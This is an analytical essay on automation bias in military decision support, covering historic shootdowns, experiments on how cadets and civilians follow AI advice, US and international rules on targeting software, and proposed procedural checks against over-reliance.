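The mistaken F-14 label looks more like automation bias. The operator saw a real reading on an electronic panel and gave it too much weight, although the panel did not indicate that the reading came from the airliner. So within about four minutes, the crew relied too much on one piece of machine data and too little on another.

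The inquiry is limited as evidence because the US military was investigating itself. The chairman placed the main responsibility on Iran and wrote that the captain had no other prudent course. The captain of the Sides, watching the same track, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

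### How much service culture explains

Kahn and colleagues argue more broadly that organisations can use similar technology but teach very different kinds of reliance on it. The evidence is strong for the Army, where written guidance, training and the later inquiries all point towards trust in the computer.

The case is weaker for the Navy. One of its main sources is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, which may reflect lessons from it. The manual warns that IFF equipment can malfunction, but it also tells crews who are short of time to assume an aircraft is an enemy if they cannot get the correct reply. A Navy crew following that instruction might well have fired at the Tornado.

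The two services also face different threats. A ballistic missile leaves operators less time to respond than most aircraft do, and Hawley accepts that a mass attack requires a high level of automation. If 20 missiles arrived within a minute, one operator would have three seconds for each. Some of the Army's trust in the computer may therefore have come from its mission rather than its culture.

Commanders can rely on people much as they rely on a system in automatic mode. The captain of the Vincennes practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. He had a skilled team, and in a fight he could not have rechecked every report himself. But once the team shared a false belief, its size offered little protection. One officer did stand up and call out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

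The same weakness reappeared in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The downed jet's two crew members survived. The Navy's investigation blamed poor cohesion across the carrier group, too little training together and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Forceful backup means crew members speaking up firmly when they think a decision is wrong. The cruiser and the jet belonged to the same service and the same carrier group, so this kind of accident can happen within a single service.

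### From seconds to days

Unlike these crews, a headquarters choosing targets or plans can usually order a new image, telephone another command or leave a doubtful target until the next day. Delay rarely endangers the staff themselves, so they can more easily insist on evidence before they act. But, as at Minab, the extra time helps only if the staff use it to gather evidence from outside the system.

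Few headquarters tools launch anything, but their workflows can still either wait for a person's approval or proceed unless someone objects. If a proposed target goes to weapons planners after 30 minutes unless an analyst stops it, a busy analyst would approve targets by doing nothing, as a Patriot operator does in automatic mode. The F/A-18 case also suggests checking that officers know what each button does. An officer who approves a list for further study should not find that the software has also sent orders to a squadron.

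Other differences make a headquarters' task harder. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a machine-learning system has no comparable list of rules to tighten. A Patriot unit could also learn fairly soon that it had hit a friendly aircraft, while a planning staff may never find out whether the plan they rejected was better. The staff would therefore learn little about when to trust the software from months of apparently successful use.

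Connecting more databases would address only some of these failures. A fuller air picture might have saved the Tornado. The Vincennes already shared tracks with the Sides, but the inquiry's timeline doesn't show the two crews comparing their judgements of the airliner. Software that joins several commands' data could help by showing where their assessments conflict, so that an officer who sees "F-14, hostile" also sees that another ship considers the same aircraft harmless.

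## The West Point experiment on following and rejecting advice

Inquiries into the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns reconstructed a few disasters in detail, but they could not show how often crews had noticed bad advice and ignored it, because nobody investigates when a missile isn't fired. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it and how often they reject it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; final journal version 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

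### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Everyone first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

The test had ten rounds. In the first five, participants had 10 seconds and could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the last five, they had 7 seconds and one of the three features was completely hidden, so they could not work out the answer from the picture alone.

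In eight of the nine conditions, participants received advice from a supposed team member after giving their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. For example, someone who had answered "friendly" might read that an algorithm still in testing had identified the aircraft as an enemy. In the ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

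The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how they described the adviser. Participants did not know this. A real system with that record would be useless, but the design gave the researchers plenty of wrong advice to study. A system that was right 95 per cent of the time would have given each participant perhaps one wrong answer across two tests.

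### How experience with AI changed the answers

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each country: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city-dwellers. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

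The curve shows only how often people switched, not how often they were wrong to do so. The top of the curve is also based on relatively few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better support. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

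Less skilled people were also more likely to switch their answers, except when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. With AI advice, people who got every practice aircraft wrong switched in over 25 per cent of rounds, compared with about 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. People followed the human analyst about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of their practice score.

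The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many participants therefore had good reason to welcome advice from any source.

### Cadets and civilians

For the West Point version, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered them a tiny amount of course credit. Fewer than half took part. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

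The main analysis uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the advice against the picture in those rounds. It sorts each trial into one of four outcomes.

| | Switched to the advice | Did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice was wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two groups failed to switch to correct advice about equally often.

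| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Followed the advice, among trials where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

### Which trials the percentages cover

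The 3.9 and 8.3 per cent in the table both measure how often cadets followed wrong advice, but they divide by different numbers of trials. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all 516 cadet trials, including those with right advice. About half of the trials, or 258, would have contained wrong advice, and 20 out of 258 is about 8 per cent. The same calculation for the public gives 143 out of 796, or about 18 per cent.

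The published estimates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public come from a statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice across both groups. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. For a commander, these higher figures are the better guide to what happens when the software is wrong. By that measure, a cadet would switch to the wrong answer about one time in 12, and a civilian nearly one time in five.

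If about 258 of the cadets' trials contained correct advice, the 229 "rejections" are 89 per cent of them. That rate may overstate how often cadets dismissed good advice, because a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to change but would still count as not switching.

Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds, and about 524 of those would have included AI advice. When there are two possible answers, random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so the cadets would have had only about 260 such trials, not 516.

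During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. If they did as well on their first answers in the test, about 199 of the 229 apparent rejections came from cadets who already agreed with the advice. That would leave roughly 30 real rejections out of 59 opportunities. This estimate is rough because the time limit may have lowered their accuracy, but it shows how misleading the label "algorithm aversion" can be here. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The measure therefore gives little support to their finding that people reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice.

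The same coding affects the other error, since a cadet who began with the same wrong answer as the algorithm would count as correctly rejecting its advice, despite ending up wrong.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' advantage, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, against 0.25 for the civilians. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI's accuracy. The share of civilians who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among the cadets, it was 7 points smaller.

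However, in the statistical model, neither background in AI nor beliefs about it predicted who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, the most knowledgeable participants should have made fewer of these errors, unless the effect is nonlinear in a way the model could not detect.

Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, about what they would have got by guessing. Somebody who is guessing loses nothing by following an algorithm that may be more accurate, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias was probably sensible. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a crude measure of skill.

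The groups also differed in ways unrelated to teaching. All the cadets attended an American military academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person still knows little about AI, so a new public sample would behave much like the old one. They could check this fairly cheaply by giving the test to civilian students at American universities now.

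### The effect of a label

The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested an adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the differences between the two testing conditions are more useful than the rates themselves. Whether the adviser was human or artificial made almost no difference to the cadets.

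In this experiment, the on-screen description of the system's testing had no connection with its accuracy, and the cadets had no way to find that out. A commander would want officers to give more weight to a tested system, but an officer in a headquarters who takes such a description at face value may trust a model in conditions where its developers never tested it.

### Officers with more experience

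Cadets have not yet commanded anyone in war. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers further along in their careers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the army might use in a large war. The descriptions varied randomly in precision, purpose, human control, regulation, civilian deaths and several other respects. The officers rated their trust in each technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

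| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision, the lowest level offered | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths affected trust more than any other factor. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was under international regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made little difference, despite much talk of an AI arms race. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

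The officers, like the cadets, gave more credit to technology that came with better evidence of performance. But Lushenko measured what they said about trust, and an officer who reports distrusting software may still approve its suggestions when tired and faced with many targets to review. Lushenko also told the officers how many civilians the technology had killed, whereas someone deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation cannot know in advance how many civilians will die.

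An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), comes closer to the work of a targeting staff. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

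These results seem to conflict with the reports that Israeli officers checked Lavender's output far less after a policy change. But volunteers in a study know that researchers are watching them, and they have no queue of targets to work through. Shereshevsky also warns against concluding too much from a single study.

A comparison between human and machine sources can also miss over-reliance on both. For example, an officer might approve 80 of 100 bad recommendations from human analysts and 70 of 100 bad ones from software. That officer trusts the software less than the analysts but still approves far too many bad strikes. So although detailed information made participants as willing to follow software as people, it also has to make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

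### Better software, less checking

The West Point experiment could not show how people behave when they work with a reliable system for months. The advice was right half the time, and participants received no feedback after the practice rounds that would have let them learn this. Research outside the military suggests that people check a system less after it has been right for a long time. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

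A likely reason is that somebody who checks 500 recommendations and finds nothing wrong learns that checking wastes time. The total number of mistakes may still fall. In a hypothetical case, an older system gives 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and the staff catch 60, so 40 get through. A better system gives only 20 wrong ones, but the staff have come to trust it and catch two, so 18 get through. The headquarters makes fewer than half as many mistakes as before, but its staff now miss 90 per cent of the software's errors. If an opponent then learns to deceive the software, the staff will be badly prepared to notice.

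The effort of checking also matters. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found over-reliance even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, and linked it to the mental load of the decision. A West Point cadet could check the algorithm by looking again at the tail of an aircraft. An officer who doubts that a building is still a barracks may have to request a new satellite image, find the analyst who wrote the original report and explain the delay to a superior. The rate in a headquarters may therefore be higher than the cadets' 8.3 per cent.

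Medicine is a useful comparison because doctors also make serious decisions with software's help. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed studies of clinical decision support and found that most show better overall performance, even though the software introduces new errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. When the software gave a wrong alert, some participants acted on it, and when it gave no alert, some missed a dangerous prescription. Interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference to these errors. The researchers had not expected this result, which fits poorly with the idea that mental load is the main cause.

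The prescribing experiment measured errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not. When the West Point participants received no advice, they also had no chance to revise their answer. The design therefore provides little evidence about staff who leave a record unchecked because the software raised no alert, as some reportedly did before the attack on the school in Minab.

Other experiments show that the benefit of advice depends on the task and on how the software presents the advice. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, highly reliable automation made people more accurate on a difficult task but not on an easy one, which they did well unaided. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that telling people how confident the system was did not help them judge when to follow it. A confidence figure such as "87 per cent" gives an officer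 nothing to check against the photograph.

### When always following the software pays

Checking the software's recommendations takes effort and people do it imperfectly, so a commander might ask whether staff should simply follow them. The answer depends on the cases where the staff's own judgment differs from the software's recommendation. In a two-way choice, such as military or civilian, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases.

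Let p be the chance that the advice is right when the officer and the software disagree. Let a be the rate at which the officer rejects right advice, and b the rate at which the officer follows wrong advice. The officer ends up right either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so the officer's final accuracy in these cases is:

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)

An officer who always defers has a = 0 and b = 1, so the formula reduces to p. An officer who never changes an answer has a = 1 and b = 0, and is right in 1 − p of the disagreements. The West Point figures of 44.4 and 3.9 per cent cannot be used as a and b because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed.

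The value of p is usually lower than the software's overall accuracy. Suppose the software classifies 1,000 sites with 90 per cent accuracy and an officer classifies them with 80 per cent accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 720 sites and both are wrong on 20. The software alone is right on 180 and the officer alone on 80, so they disagree on 260 sites, and the software is right on 69 per cent of those. The table compares four ways of handling the disagreements.

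| What the officer does | Right in the 260 disagreements | Right in all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 80 | 800 |
| Always defers to the software | 180 | 900 |
| Rejects 50% of right advice, follows 10% of wrong advice | 162 | 882 |
| Rejects 20% of right advice, follows 10% of wrong advice | 216 | 936 |

The officer in the third row catches nine out of ten wrong recommendations but also rejects so many right ones that the software would do better alone. The officer in the last row does better than both the software and the unaided human. Checking raises accuracy only when the officer rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones, that is, when (1 − p)(1 − b) is greater than pa.

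Improving on the software's advice by rejecting some of it becomes harder as the software improves. If the advice is right in 99 per cent of disagreements, an officer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong advice must reject less than 1 per cent of the right advice to improve decisions on average. No way of handling disagreements helps with the 20 sites that both got wrong. A staff that takes its facts from the same outdated record as its software will share many more errors with it.

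### When rare errors kill many people

An accuracy score counts a missed fuel depot and a bombed school as one mistake each. To see why this matters, suppose that in 1,000 cases the software labels a site military and the officer thinks it is civilian. Suppose also that the software is right in 990 of them and that each mistaken strike kills 100 people.

If the officers always defer, they are right 99 per cent of the time, but they attack ten civilian sites and kill 1,000 people. If they instead check the advice, and in doing so reject 10 per cent of the right advice and follow 20 per cent of the wrong advice, they leave 99 real military sites alone but attack only two civilian sites and kill 200 people. Checking saves 800 civilians, yet it makes performance much worse by the usual measure, because accuracy falls to about 90 per cent.

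Whether those 800 lives justify 99 missed targets depends on what the targets would have done. Counting lives alone, deferring to the software is better only if each site left standing would kill more than about eight people. A fuel depot probably would not, particularly if the staff can check it again and strike it the next day. A missile launcher preparing to fire at a city might kill far more, and it may be gone before anyone can check. The same officer could therefore be right to insist on a fresh image of the depot but accept the same software's assessment of the launcher.

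## Rules and procedures against over-reliance

Rules partly determine whether an officer must get a fresh image of a fuel depot before approving a strike. The law of war requires some checking regardless of what software the staff use. American policy on military AI covers weapons in much more detail than advisory software.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomy in war is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must also test each weapon against an enemy who adapts, and give operators an interface they can readily understand. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. If the algorithm, the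 intended targets or the likely enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack, such as Patriot and Aegis, generally don't need the senior review.

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven appears to be exempt because it ranks and displays targets but launches nothing. The directive does cover the missile fired at the target, as a semi-autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition of these weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The definition does not depend on how the operator selected them, so an officer who accepts the top entry on a list after ten seconds meets it just as one who studies the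 site for two hours does.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this gap rests on a mistaken belief that software leaves human judgement intact as long as it only advises. In their view, the software narrows the choices before a person sees them. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to require one named person accountable for each engagement, a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare", and careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. An extended directive would still not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out.

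### The reply that existing rules are enough

Others respond that decision support is already under control. An opinion article in Global Security Review stresses that analysts still verify intelligence and lawyers still review targets. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply whether a target came from Maven or a paper map, and a commander cannot transfer responsibility to software.

Another objection to treating such software as a weapon is practical. Developers may change a system like Maven every week, and requiring three senior officials to approve each change would also delay repairs, such as the checks that Palantir added after the attack on the school in Minab.

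The reply is right about who is responsible, but it is less helpful on how to prevent mistakes, since the Minab target passed its reviews under the existing rules. In its strict legal sense, command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that the commanders knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. An honest mistake based on an outdated record is often not a crime, so the threat of prosecution does little to make staff check for outdated records.

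The Pentagon could apply just one part of the directive to decision-support software by requiring a new test whenever the model, the main data sources or the purpose changes substantially. This would cover replacing Claude inside Maven but not minor changes to the interface.

### American policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). They called for an "AI-first" force. AFCEA, a defence-technology association, quotes a passage directing the department to redesign its workflows as though today's AI had existed when people first created them. Such a redesign might eliminate much retyping, but it might also remove checks that look redundant, such as a phone call between two analysts that regularly caught mistakes. Defence Secretary Hegseth said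 in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

In April, the military approved but did not publish a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's advice to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tools they use. But it also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, much as a Patriot crew does in automatic mode. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

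In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI across the national security agencies, including decision support. The agencies must develop standard testing methods and a curriculum that teaches staff the limitations of AI as well as its capabilities. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but did not require the update to cover decision support, so the Pentagon could comply and still leave Maven out. The paragraph on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but doesn't mention verifying targets.

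Under section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite, a Pentagon team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could improve the language model inside Maven, but testing the model alone would not show whether a tired targeting officer notices when it is wrong.

The Pentagon already had guidance on responsible AI, a 2021 memo with six tenets that include real-time monitoring. In October 2026 GAO reported on how ten of more than 300 AI projects were applying it. Officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some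 of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### The duty to take feasible precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and they must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the target turns out to be civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* treats the duty to verify as the legal basis for safeguards on targeting software.

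The United States and India have not joined the protocol, but most governments regard the basic duty as customary law, which binds every state. The American military accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Ordering a satellite image is not feasible for a Patriot crew, but it usually is for a headquarters, unless its commanders have set too fast a pace. They may have a good reason for that pace, such as achieving surprise, but if haste always counted as an excuse, a headquarters could reduce its legal duties by choosing to move faster.

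Better software can also make more precautions feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes an argument that decision support helps armed forces comply with the law because it analyses more information in less time. If software can find within a minute every target whose imagery is more than five years old, a commander would struggle to argue that the search was impracticable.

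### Where advice can weaken verification

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on reports of Israel's use of these systems since October 2023. They argue that the software does more than assist people and increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They also find that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight. Decision support can affect every phase of the joint targeting cycle, whereas autonomous weapons operate mainly in phase 5, the attack itself.

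Suppose the staff want to stop an enemy fleet from sailing, and a clinic stands beside the port's fuel depot. In phase 1, they search their databases for targets that would serve this aim. An old record lists the clinic as part of the depot, so the search returns it. In phase 2, an analyst opens an image of the clinic, which the software has already labelled "fuel storage". The analyst may ask only whether the image is consistent with fuel storage, rather than what the building is, and a lorry parked outside seems to confirm the label.

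The mistake then affects the estimate of civilian harm in phase 3. Software that has no record of patients may return zero, and planners may choose a larger bomb than they would use next to a clinic. In phase 4 the commander weighs that zero against the value of stopping the fleet. Lawyers generally judge such a decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) applies this standard to AI-assisted targeting. There is much less agreement on how far a reasonable commander should trust the software.

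In phase 5 a pilot may be the last person able to recognise the clinic, but the pilot's screen may show the same wrong label, and a cruise missile has no pilot. Phase 6 can spread the error to later attacks. If the assessment software detects the predicted roof collapse, it may record a successful strike on a fuel depot, and developers may later train a model on that record.

### What the international texts require

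The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which covers decision support as well as weapons but is not legally binding.

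UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a draft in 2025 that included measures against automation bias among operators. The draft concerns weapons that identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. The negotiators' mandate, which ran until a treaty review conference in November 2026, covered only weapons, so even full agreement would not have regulated software that only proposes targets.

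According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while the American directive refers to "human judgment".

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 and the matching customary duty | Parties to the protocol; every state under customary law | Yes, when staff use it to plan or decide on an attack |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon and its forces | Only software that forms part of a weapon |
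| Joint targeting doctrine (2026) | American joint forces, as official guidance | Yes, with a warning about over-reliance |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | US national security agencies, though outsiders cannot enforce it in court | Yes, in general terms |
| Section 1533 | The Pentagon | Yes, if the framework assesses the models inside it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody | Yes, including training on automation bias |
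| UN draft (2025) | Nobody | No |

The duty to take feasible precautions is the only rule here that binds every headquarters, and it does not specify how staff should check software output. Commands have to work out most of those procedures themselves.

### How much time checking would take

The usual objection to extra checks is that they slow decisions. The table estimates how much time five possible checks would take at the pace of the Iran campaign, when American forces struck an average of 342 targets a day. The minutes for each check are assumptions.

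| Check | Time allowed | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the age and source of the data | 1 minute per target | 5.7 |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the advice | 5 minutes per target | 28.5 |
| A separate review using fresh evidence | 50 minutes per target | 285 |
| Seven planted errors | 1 hour each | 7 |
| Writing a reason for accepting or overriding | 1 minute per target | 5.7 |

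The total is about 332 hours, or 28 people working 12-hour shifts. Even if Maven saved only a tenth of the staff its supporters claim, a command could run all five checks several times over. Finding 28 people with enough experience would be the harder problem.

Ten reviewers can check ten planned targets at once, but a 50-minute review is still too slow for a missile launcher that will drive away in 15 minutes. The longest check would therefore have been impractical for many of the targets that appeared during the fighting.

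### Limits on when staff may use a tool

Limits on use are meant to keep software out of conditions it hasn't been tested in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that commanders set the time, place and context for using each system, and adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. A command might allow a model to look for ships at sea but not in a crowded port, or let a chatbot summarise reports but not propose targets.

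The case for written limits rests on evidence that AI systems perform worse in new settings, as Maven's first models did. There is much less evidence that such limits remain effective during a war. The standby procedure for Patriot launchers did not prevent a second friendly-fire loss, and Israeli checks on Lavender reportedly loosened after policy changed.

Setting a limit on the tool's use takes little time, but staff must do the work by hand whenever the tool is off. A limit becomes a formality if it is as broad as "all targeting in the theatre", or if any officer can waive it without giving a reason. A cap on numbers would be harder to interpret loosely. For example, six reviewers who each work ten hours and need 50 minutes per target can check 72 targets a day, so if the software proposes 300, the other 228 must wait.

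### Training people on the software's failures

Training should teach officers where a particular tool goes wrong, such as confusing ambulances with military lorries or giving old reports today's date. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the debate about how people interact with such software, an important part of which is critical assessment of the software's output. Beyond training, CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination before they qualify, and units to renew their certification regularly.

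There is little evidence that such training works. The West Point study could not show that teaching explained the cadets' advantage, and Hawley found that Patriot crews' errors continued in tests after the Army revised its training.

Two days of training a year for a staff of 100 would take 200 working days, most of them in peacetime. Commands would probably cut this to an hour of slides on automation bias and an easy quiz. Officers may remember the term and still accept a wrong target, so the exam should use the actual software and include cases where it makes mistakes. The exam should also change whenever the model does, because a new version may make different mistakes.

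### Showing the age and source of the data

An officer who sees "last image: 2019" has a specific reason to ask for a new one. Showing the date is meant to prevent attacks based on outdated records, such as the one at Minab. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapon designers to use data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Extending that requirement to targeting software seems a modest step.

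The date on a record must be the date of the observation. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a site's name yesterday, the record may look a day old even though nobody has examined the building for seven years. The source also matters, since several reports may repeat one informant.

No experiment described so far tested dates on their own. The studies of confidence figures and extra detail do not show that either helps people tell good advice from bad.

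An officer can read a record's date in seconds but may need hours to act on it. If most records carry an old-data warning, officers will learn to close it. A command could instead stop a building's record from advancing if its image is more than a year old, until somebody obtains a new image or signs a written exception. For trucks, the limit would need to be minutes or hours.

### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

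Having people write down their own assessment first is meant to stop the software's first suggestion from anchoring them, as Donovan's plan anchored officers in the US Army War College's wargame. With a written assessment of their own, those officers would have had something to compare with the plan. Wood and colleagues also warn that the way decision-support software frames a choice can undermine careful judgement.

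The evidence that answering before seeing advice helps is suggestive at best. Every participant in the West Point experiment answered first, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so helped. A command could run a cheap follow-up with its own staff, randomly assigning half the participants to see the advice first.

Even at five minutes per target, this was the second most time-consuming check in the table. Staff could reserve it for buildings and for attacks likely to harm civilians. It works only if the analyst can see evidence, such as an unlabelled image, without the software's conclusion. An analyst could comply without judging anything by writing "unclear" every time. The command also needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending them to a third person, or the analyst will soon learn to change the first answer to match the software's.

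### Separate reviewers

A second reviewer needs different evidence to catch what the first missed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to review each target at every stage could repeat the problem at Minab, where many approvals relied on one record. Ten minutes of review at each of the five phases up to the attack would take the same 285 hours a day as the single 50-minute check in the table, and would probably find fewer errors if every reviewer reread the same file.

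The reviewer also needs some independence from whoever wants the strike. An analyst whose commander is waiting for 1,000 targets by Saturday may hesitate to remove 50 of them. An analyst in another command could remove them more easily but may know less about the area. Outside analysts cannot vet every target, so commands would have to reserve their reviews for old, doubtful or especially dangerous cases.

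A review can also become a formality if reviewers are asked to check too little. Israeli analysts told journalists that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman mistakenly flagged as a militant, but not one man mistaken for another. Reviewers should have to record what evidence they examined and what would have made them reject the target.

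### Planted errors

A command can deliberately add wrong recommendations to the software's output, which is meant to keep staff alert when the software is usually right. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Counting how many planted errors staff catch would also measure how well they check, and real operations usually lack such a measure.

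The test needs correct recommendations too, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every planted error and also block every valid target.

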